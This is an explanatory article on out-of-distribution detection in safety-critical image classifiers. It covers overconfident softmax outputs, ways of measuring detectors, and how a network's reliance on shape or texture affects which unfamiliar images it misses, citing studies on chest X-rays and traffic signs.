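# Out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical vision systems

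## What it means for an image to be unfamiliar to a classifier

An image classifier is a computer program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one or more classes from a fixed list. It learns the classes from labelled examples and returns an answer for any picture in the right format, even one that belongs to no class on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify such pictures while the classifier is in use, so that a doctor, a driver or a fallback system can take over. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and discusses OOD detection alongside related research areas with much the same aim, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open set recognition.

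In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) trained CheXNet, a 121-layer network for finding lung disease, on 78,468 chest X-rays with fifteen possible labels (fourteen diseases and "no finding"). They then gave it X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts. They report that the network rejected none of these images and classified every one as showing lung disease.

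Hospital staff file X-rays and link them to patient records partly by hand, so when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, a knee X-ray can be labeled "chest" by mistake. If the hospital uses the classifier to decide which images a radiologist reads first, a knee X-ray with a confident false diagnosis moves up the queue, and a patient with a collapsed lung waits longer.

### From pixels to probabilities

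A classifier works in stages, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write compactly. Most of the network is an encoder $h$, which turns the pixels $x$ into a list of numbers, the features $h(x)$. Training shapes the features so that they separate the classes, and they may respond to an object's outline, its surface texture or both, a balance that affects which unfamiliar images slip through. A last linear layer multiplies the features by one set of weights per class and adds a constant, which gives one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

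$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is what most papers mean by the classifier's confidence.

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that fits every class badly, but one slightly less badly than the others, can therefore receive the same confidence as a good match. Tripling the original logits to 6, 3 and 0 raises the top probability to 95% without changing the order of the classes.

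CheXNet computes a separate probability for each label instead of using softmax, since a patient can have two diseases at once. It could therefore, in principle, return low probabilities for every label. But every chest X-ray in its training data had at least one label, even if only "no finding", so no training example had that output as its target.

High confidence on strange inputs can also result from the structure of the network itself, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves. Many image networks alternate linear arithmetic with a simple non-linear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the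 input. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. For almost every starting input, one class has a faster rate than all the others, so its lead keeps growing and softmax gives it a probability that approaches 100%. This happens regardless of what the input depicts. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, does not prevent it, because the lead still grows without limit.

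The effect comes from the architecture rather than from classification itself. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, an older design whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes as that distance grows.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, but pixel values are limited, so it does not directly cover real images. The accompanying experiments are closer to practice. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, random noise had to be magnified by a median factor of 8.1 before confidence reached 99.9%. Even with the magnified noise forced back into the valid pixel range, the network gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. Extra training that penalised confidence on noise cut that share to 3.4%, but the same training left it at 50.2% for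 a network that reads house numbers.

The result was less extreme for ordinary unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on test images of its own ten classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on photographs of other classes. Average confidence was therefore lower on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to separate them cleanly from familiar ones.

### Which differences count

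Familiar, or in-distribution, images come from the same kind of data as the training images. All other images are out of distribution, and they can differ from the training data in more than one way. Yang and colleagues describe the data as a joint distribution over images $X$ and labels $Y$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes while the set of classes stays the same. Under semantic shift, classes appear that were not among the training labels. The table gives examples for two classifiers, several of them based on cases in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review by safety engineers at the University of York.

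| Term | Classifier of chest X-rays | Classifier of European traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | A sharp frontal chest X-ray showing a disease on the list | A listed sign in daylight |
| Covariate shift | The same disease in a blurred image or a side view | The same sign at night or in fog |
| Semantic shift | An X-ray of a wrist | A Chinese traffic sign |
| Near-OOD | A sharp frontal chest X-ray of a lung condition missing from the list | A newly introduced sign with the usual red border |
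| Far-OOD | A holiday photograph | A shop window |

Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how closely an unfamiliar image resembles the training data, but researchers define the terms differently. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "near" for semantic shift alone and "far" for semantic and covariate shift together. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes near-OOD sets as usually similar to the training set in content and style. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measure the distance between data sets with CLIP, a model that links images to text, and sort them into near, middle and far groups. Nearness depends on the training data, so by their measure house numbers are a middle case for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 but a far one for a classifier trained on TinyImageNet, a more varied set of photographs.

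The kind of unfamiliarity also greatly affects how hard detection is. Cao and colleagues removed four conditions from the training data of a chest X-ray classifier and tested whether detectors would flag X-rays showing those conditions. No method did significantly better than guessing, although many of them adequately detected unrelated pictures and badly prepared X-rays.

Even semantic shift can be hard to define. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. A cat belongs to a new class if the classifier has learned "dog", but it is an unusual example of a known class if the classifier has actually learned "animal". While building a test set of images from new classes, they also found that some of these classes overlapped with known ones. For example, "frozen dessert" contains "ice cream", and violas and violins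 look alike unless they are side by side. Selecting 637 classes without these problems took 20 hours of manual work.

The same image can be familiar under one definition and unfamiliar under another. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has learned stop signs only from clear-weather photographs and is then shown one in thick fog. Most research on OOD detection looks for new classes, and by that standard the foggy sign is familiar. *COOkeD* counts such images as in distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. If the standard is the distribution of the images, the sign is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues accept this stricter definition for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where a model may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. A third definition, which the *ImageNet-OOD* paper calls failure detection, counts an image as in distribution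 if the classifier gets it right and out of distribution otherwise, so the foggy sign could be either.

In practice, many detectors flag images that are familiar under the new-class definition. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading methods rely so heavily on changes in appearance that they can easily mistake known classes in a new style for unfamiliar ones. In a car, this mistake would trigger alarms in fog for signs that the classifier reads correctly.

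Safety engineers add another boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. The ODD may not match the training data. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe, while a rare European sign with a handful of training images is inside it but may still be beyond what the model has learned. Fog can be inside or outside the ODD, depending on how much of it the designers allowed for. There is dispute over whether any of the usual research definitions meets safety engineers' needs.

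### Detection, robustness and misclassification

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar differs from robustness, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines as the ability to keep predictions accurate under perturbations. For the stop sign in fog, a robust classifier outputs "stop", while a detector for changes in appearance raises an alarm. A system may need either response or both. Robustness does not apply to a Chinese sign with no counterpart on the list, because no available answer is correct, so only detection can help.

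Making a classifier robust to a change in its images can conflict with detecting that change. In the extreme case, if an encoder were so robust to fog that it produced identical features for clear and foggy signs, a detector using those features could not detect the fog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) addresses this conflict with a combined measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy.

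Misclassification detection is another separate task. It aims to find the classifier's own errors, whatever their cause, and many of these occur on familiar images. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues misclassified about 9% of the test images from its own ten classes, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have caught none of those errors. The best methods also differ. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at finding misclassifications, while the best scores for finding unfamiliar images varied with the type of network and how far the images were from the training data.

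### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

Nearly all detectors reduce an image to a single number, the detector score, and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. By convention, a higher score usually means a more familiar image, so the system accepts images at or above the threshold and flags the rest. Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more familiar ones, and choosing a threshold for a system in operation is a separate problem.

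Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing one threshold. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

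Suppose four familiar images score 9, 8, 7 and 4, and four unfamiliar ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 16 possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, the familiar image scores higher in all but one (4 against 6), so the AUROC is 15/16, or 93.75%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. Lower is better. With only four familiar images, accepting 95% means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 4. One of the four unfamiliar images, with a score of 6, also passes, so FPR95 is 25%.

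A classifier can have a fairly good AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their CIFAR-10 network to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC was 85.0%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. An AUROC can also fall far below 50%. When the researchers altered noise images to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC dropped to 3.5%, which means the network was almost always more confident about the noise than about the real photographs.

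Papers also disagree on which group they call "positive". Hein and colleagues and the *ImageNet-OOD* paper treat familiar images as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepted. Cao and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as positive, so they call a missed unfamiliar image a false negative. The AUROC is the same either way, provided the direction of the score is reversed too, but FPR95 is not. If the unfamiliar score of 3 in the example were 5 and familiar images were positive, the threshold of 4 would let through two of the four unfamiliar images, and FPR95 would be 50%. If unfamiliar images were positive, the threshold would have to be above 6 to catch all four of them. It would then flag one of the four familiar images, and FPR95 would be 25%. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, also has two versions. "False alarm", for a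 familiar image that the detector flags, and "miss", for an unfamiliar image that it accepts, are safer terms.

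## How reliance on shape and texture is measured and changed

In most photographs, an object's shape and texture point to the same class. A cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer does not reveal which one the classifier used. Researchers can test this by removing a cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and four neural networks the same objects as photographs, black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They recognised almost all of the photographs but far fewer of the silhouettes than people did, and the gap was wider still for edge drawings.

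The networks may have failed because they depend on texture, or because they were trained only on photographs, which look very different from drawings. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that look more like photographs but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

### The cue-conflict test

The images come from style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features in a neural network match those of the first picture in spatial layout and those of the second in statistics that ignore position, such as which features tend to occur together. If the first picture shows a cat and the second shows elephant skin, the result is a cat shape with the texture of elephant skin.

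"Shape" here means all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not only its outer edge. "Texture" means a pattern whose statistics stay the same across the image. Repeated objects can also form a texture, as in a picture full of bottles.

The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 images. Both sets covered the same 16 everyday classes, such as cat, car and bottle, and all four networks had classified every source picture correctly. The shape and texture conflict in 1,200 of the combined images and belong to the same class in the other 80.

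Ten people took the main version of the test. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. A noise pattern followed, to limit further processing in the visual system and make the comparison with the networks fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. In the instructions, the researchers did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer. The networks received the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 classes onto the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

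The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

The share of decisions based on shape rather than texture was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that scans the image with small filters). The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

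The shape-bias formula counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 chose the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%, but this calculation excludes about 40% of the images. Scores for the same network also vary between papers. AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9% in the original study and 28.2% in the one by Hermann and colleagues, so comparisons are safer within one paper than across papers.

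### What changes the bias

A network can classify much of ImageNet from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant parts of an image to each other. The correct class was among its five highest-ranked classes for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If such small patches are this informative, a network has little need to learn outlines during training.

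To remove the shortcut, the same researchers built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting randomly chosen from a collection of 79,434. This preserved the contours, but the texture no longer indicated the class. After training on these images, the patch network reached only 10.0% accuracy on them, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0% and its shape bias rose to 81%. The training images were made with a different style-transfer method than the test images, so the rise in shape bias is not specific to one method.

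Hermann and colleagues looked for less artificial causes and remedies. They first checked whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small ones. They concluded that the bias toward texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet and not from the design of the networks.

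Standard training contributes to texture bias. To add variety, it shows the network random crops as small as 8% of the picture, which often cut away an object's outline. Using central crops raised the shape bias, as did random colour changes, blur and noise, which make texture a less dependable cue. Combining all these changes with larger crops and longer training brought ResNet-50's shape bias to 62.2%. The network became better at recognising shapes as well as worse at recognising textures. The share of images it assigned to their shape class rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share assigned to their texture class fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

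Adversarial training has a similar effect, although its purpose is different. During training, an algorithm makes tiny pixel changes to each image, chosen to cause the largest possible error, and the network learns to classify it correctly anyway. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports that this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 70%. Two further tests, in which shape and texture cues did not conflict, also suggested greater reliance on shape. On silhouettes, the adversarially trained network scored 22.3%, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary one. On photographs cut into squares and shuffled, which destroys the outline but keeps local texture, it scored 34.5%, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary one.

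| Change to the training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Central instead of random crops (Hermann and colleagues) | 19.5% → 28.4% | 76.6% → 70.7% |
| Colour changes, blur, noise, larger crops, longer training (Hermann and colleagues) | 19.5% → 62.2% | 76.6% → 71.1% |
| Adversarial training (Chen and colleagues) | 22.2% → 70.4% | 76.1% → 57.9% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only (Geirhos and colleagues) | 22.1% → 81% | 76.1% → 60.2% |

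All four changes lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. But when Geirhos and colleagues trained on ordinary and stylised images together and then trained further on ordinary ones, accuracy was 76.7%, slightly above the starting point.

Architecture matters less in these experiments. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that replaces convolution with attention, a mechanism that weighs image positions by their content. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. More training data alone is not enough to increase shape bias either. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper found the same shape bias, 21%, in a standard ResNet-50 and in one trained with 100 million additional images.

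### What the hidden layers retain

A network that classifies images by texture may still represent shape internally. Hermann and colleagues tested this by freezing trained networks and training a simple linear classifier on the activations of one layer at a time to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Using AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier identified shape correctly for 77.9% of images and texture for 65.6%. Near the end of ResNet-50, just before features are averaged over the whole image, it identified shape for 66.2% and texture for 80.9%. In both networks, the classifier identified shape less accurately from the layers after these.

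An out-of-distribution detector that reads a network's hidden layers has access to shape information that barely affects the predicted class. A detector that reads only the logits has less of this information, because the last layers discard part of it. Even a detector with access to shape information may not use it. A linear classifier can learn to pick out a weak signal, but a detector that measures distances between feature vectors responds mostly to the features that vary most.

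### Disputes over the measurement

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) borrows a procedure from research on how children learn words. Each trial has three images: an anchor, one image with the anchor's shape and one with its texture. The researchers compared the features from the network's second-to-last layer and recorded which of the two images was closer to the anchor. They counted every trial. On the original cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's features for the shape match were closer to the anchor's in only 2% of trials.

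Their main criticism is that style transfer spreads the texture over the entire picture, whereas in experiments with children, as in the real world, the texture stays inside the object. When the researchers gradually faded the background to white, the shape bias rose in every network. With a fully white background, all of the networks favoured shape, ResNet-50 only slightly and vision transformers (networks built on attention) in 70% to 80% of trials. They report much the same pattern with the original classification procedure. A low shape bias on the standard images therefore partly reflects how much of each image the texture covers.

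Under the new procedure, even an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights showed a fairly strong shape bias. The researchers suspected that this was because the anchor and its shape match overlapped pixel by pixel. When they moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still favoured shape, but to more varied degrees. A preference for shape in this test is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what objects look like.

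Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the test's images, formula and list of permitted answers. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so many of the textures are hard to recognise. The shape-bias ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Restricting answers to 16 classes can also misrepresent a network's answer. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat" because "rabbit" is not a permitted answer. With all 1,000 classes allowed, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in an average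 of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each image presents its cue in as pure a form as possible. The score depends on the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all the network's answers to image $i$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

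A correct first choice scores 1, a correct second choice 0.5 and a correct hundredth choice 0.01. These scores give a sensitivity to shape and a sensitivity to texture, and the preference for shape is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. By this measure ResNet-50 is almost balanced, with a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images.

Both results can be right. Pure-cue images test how well a network classifies by shape or texture alone, while cue-conflict images test which cue it follows when the two point to different classes. A network could classify about equally well with either cue alone and still follow texture when they conflict.

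The results for adversarial training are harder to reconcile. Across twelve adversarially trained networks, REFINED-BIAS found no significant change in preference, while the cue-conflict test found a large shift towards shape. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence for REFINED-BIAS, because they did not expect adversarial training to affect the balance between shape and texture. But Chen and colleagues also found signs of a shift towards shape using silhouettes and shuffled photographs, which involve no style transfer, so that expectation is open to doubt.

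### Newer models

Some larger models score far higher than ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict test. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers. With two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to the test image, had the generator reconstruct it once for each class name, and picked the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original. Imagen reached a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%, within the range of 92% to 99% for individual people. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on four billion images, reached 87%. CLIP scored 80% with one text prompt per class and 57% with a set of 80 prompts, so the wording around a class name can change the result considerably.

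In 2026, Kim and colleagues measured OpenCLIP, an openly available relative of CLIP, and DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels. All six models they tested had a significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, although the cue-conflict test did not show a clear shape preference for OpenCLIP. Strong texture bias is therefore best documented for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone. These networks remain relevant. Gavrikov and Keuper describe ResNet-50 as representative of the networks developers use when they must train from scratch with limited computing power.

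### Does shape bias make a classifier robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a classifier that relies on shape is more accurate on distorted images, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. The evidence for and against this claim is about classification accuracy, not whether a detector would flag the distorted images.

On every distortion tested except blur, a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet beat one trained on ordinary ImageNet, though it had seen none of the distortions in training. ImageNet-C is a benchmark with 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, fog and blur. Training on ordinary and stylised images together lowered the error score on this benchmark from 76.7 to 69.3.

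However, stylised training both makes texture useless and exposes the network to a wide variety of appearances. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, which keep contours and remove texture but add no variety of style. All the networks also learned from ordinary photographs and were about equally accurate on clean images.

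| Training images besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the network's shape answers but left it slightly less robust than one trained on photographs alone. The most robust network gave relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. The experiment used only 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, but they report that the findings extend to 200 classes and deeper networks.

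They also found that an ordinary network already contains much of the necessary information. When they used blurred images to adjust only its normalisation layers, which rescale the features, accuracy under blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. This is impractical as a defence because the distortion must be known in advance, but it fits the finding that shape features are present in networks but carry too little weight.

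Other ways of raising shape bias also did not reliably improve accuracy on altered images. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 70% but classified 48.8% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary version. Their AlexNet did improve. When Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with added noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, but its accuracy across 17 sets of altered images rose only from 56% to 57%.

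Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, found that the effect of shape bias on accuracy depends on how the images are altered. They trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations and tested it on the same 17 sets. As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on noise, blur and similar distortions. The rise is partly built in, because the style group includes the cue-conflict images used to calculate the shape-bias score, while the distortion group does not. Shifting the training images sideways, however, improved accuracy on both groups and on ordinary images.

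Gavrikov and Keuper took 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training and compared their shape bias with their accuracy on ordinary images, corrupted images, artistic renditions and adversarial attacks. The clearest pattern was that networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary images. Among networks without adversarial training, the only other relationship was a moderate one between shape bias and accuracy on renditions such as sketches and cartoons. Adversarially trained networks followed a different curve, and those that balanced shape and texture did best on renditions and attacks. Earlier studies often mixed architectures, which may explain some of the disagreement between findings. For instance, Hermann and colleagues compared 16 different high-performing networks and found that the more accurate ones had more shape bias.

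Whether shape or texture is more reliable also depends on the object and on how the image is corrupted. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues trained networks on pictures reduced to either shape or texture. Texture gave higher accuracy on 64 classes of animals (74% against 69%), while shape gave higher accuracy on 64 classes of man-made objects (71% against 62%). They also compared a shape-biased and a texture-biased network on 15 corruptions. The shape-biased network was more accurate on average (45.6% against 41.3%), but the texture-biased network was more accurate on all four types of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends contours and leaves fine patterns largely intact.

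Even for blur, robustness does not consistently rise or fall with shape bias. Stylised training made ResNet-50 more vulnerable to blur, yet Imagen, which had the highest shape bias of all, recognised blurred images about as well as people did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that their stylised network relied on sharp edges, which blur removes. Jaini and colleagues suspect that Imagen's denoising process favours the coarse structure of an image, which blur preserves. Both networks count as shape-biased because the score does not distinguish between reliance on sharp edges and reliance on coarse structure.

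## How the weighting of shape and texture affects which unfamiliar images are missed

A post-hoc detector is added to a trained classifier without retraining it, and it uses only that classifier's features and logits. If a classifier of wild animals relies mainly on texture, an unknown object with a familiar texture, such as a leopard-print sofa, can produce a high logit and be missed by the detector. The detector is more likely to miss unknown objects with a familiar outline, such as a garden statue of a leopard, if the classifier relies mainly on shape.

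### What lowers a detector score

The highest logit is one of the simplest detector scores. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that it works because unknown objects lack features the network has learned, and that the network represents little or nothing of what is new about them. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes activated an average of about ten features above a fixed level, while images of the other four activated about six.

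In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on eight classes, including dogs and boats, and blurred the object in each image to find which features respond to it. They then tested 857 images of seven other classes. Features that respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the scores. A detector misses the unfamiliar images with the highest scores, and in those images these features contributed more to the logit than they do in an average familiar image.

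The same mechanism produces false alarms when something hides a known object. When the researchers blurred the known objects but left the unknown ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. They also expect the detector to miss an unknown object that appears in the same picture as a known one, because the known object keeps the score high.

This kind of detector cannot respond to features the network never learned, and *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* argues that this causes consistent misses.

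That paper, from 2023, proposes a way to capture new features as unexplained observations and reports fewer misses as a result. Other information gets lost in the last layer. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that small weights in this layer shrink features that could help separate known from unknown classes. Their detector uses the features both before and after this weighting, and they report better results than earlier methods. In a texture-reliant network, the shrunken features may well include shape, since Hermann and colleagues could still read shape from the hidden layers of such networks.

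### A toy example

The following example uses invented numbers to isolate the effect of the weighting. Each input has a shape match and a texture match with the closest known class, both between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ is the classifier's reliance on shape:

$$\text{best logit} = 10 \times \big(w \times \text{shape match} + (1-w) \times \text{texture match}\big)$$

The detector accepts an image if its best logit is above 5.

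| Input | Shape match | Texture match | Score at w = 0.2 (texture-reliant) | Score at w = 0.8 (shape-reliant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary known object | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.0, accepted | 9.0, accepted |
| Unknown object, known texture | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.4, accepted | 2.6, flagged |
| Known outline, unknown texture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.6, flagged | 7.4, accepted |
| Strange in both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0, flagged | 1.0, flagged |

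Raising $w$ from 0.2 to 0.8 corrects the error in the second row but may create one in the third. The last row stays at 1 at any weighting, so the two classifiers would look identical on a test set full of such inputs.

An even weighting does not remove the problem. At $w = 0.5$ both mixed inputs score exactly 5, so the detector flags them. If the weaker match rose from 0.1 to 0.2, however, the score would be 5.5 and both would pass. A stricter threshold of 8 would catch both mixed inputs at either weighting, but it would also flag a known object in a poor photograph if both matches were 0.6, since the score would be 6.

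The exchange happens because the formula adds the two matches, so a strong match on one cue makes up for a weak match on the other. The last layer of a real classifier also adds contributions from its features. A score based on the smaller of the two matches would flag all three unusual inputs, including known objects that merely have an unusual surface.

Another way to improve detection is to add features, without shifting weight between shape and texture. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes of small photographs and another on the same ten plus 80 more. They used only the logits of the original ten as detector scores, and the extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. In terms of the toy example, more specific features may lower an unknown object's match with the known classes.

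### Whether a known outline with an unknown texture should pass

An unknown object with a known texture belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so accepting it is a miss under any usual definition. A known shape with an unfamiliar texture is less clear. A car covered in advertising is still a car, so flagging it is a false alarm if only new classes count as unfamiliar. But in a chest X-ray, an unfamiliar pattern inside a normal lung outline may be a disease the classifier has no class for. A classifier that relies on shape would handle the car well but could miss the disease.

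In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) regard a known class with a changed appearance as a test of robustness rather than OOD detection. *TASTE* (2026) instead counts CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, noise, blur or rotation as unfamiliar. By that standard, softmax confidence is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 50.7% for noise and 55.0% for brightness. Under Ming and colleagues' definition, a detector should ignore these changes.

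### Unknown images that share a cue with the training data

Ming and colleagues measured something close to the second row of the table, using backgrounds instead of textures. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often each kind appeared on its usual background. They then showed it scenes of water and land that belonged to neither class, and tested an energy detector, which combines all the logits into one score. Its FPR95 was 59.9% when backgrounds matched the birds half the time, and so carried no information, and 74.4% when they matched 90% of the time. These are averages over four runs that varied by about 12 percentage points, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

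The network's answers suggest the same cause. It classified 93.9% of the unfamiliar images with water as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land as landbirds. The problem also occurred with a cue unrelated to backgrounds. Most of the grey-haired people in a second network's training photographs were men, and that network labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

The paper also includes a proof for a simplified two-class problem. Suppose an input has no real evidence for either class but does contain a misleading cue of strength $s$, to which the classifier gives weight $2\beta$. If the classes are equally common, the probability of the first class is

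$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta s}}$$

Without the cue, $p$ is 50%. It rises to 95% when $2\beta s$ reaches 3 and approaches 100% as the cue gets stronger. A confidence threshold cannot catch such an input if familiar images have similar confidence.

Using the features instead of the logits helped only partly. Ming and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. With a 70% match between birds and backgrounds, it missed 0.8% of unrelated images, such as house numbers and indoor scenes, but 69.4% of the empty water and land scenes. A detector based on Gram matrices, which record how features occur together, still missed 58.3% of those scenes.

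Medical tissue is a more direct case of shared texture. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports tests of a distance-based detector on DINOv2 features. For colon tissue, FPR95 was 0.35% on images from other domains but 100% on tissue classes left out of the training data, worse than the 95% expected from guessing. The paper attributes this failure to the colon classes all having the same tissue texture. Clothing items have distinct silhouettes, and their FPR95 for left-out classes was lower, at 63.3%, which fits that explanation. However, satellite images had a similar rate of 65.1%, so distinct outlines are probably not the only thing that makes a left-out class easier to detect.

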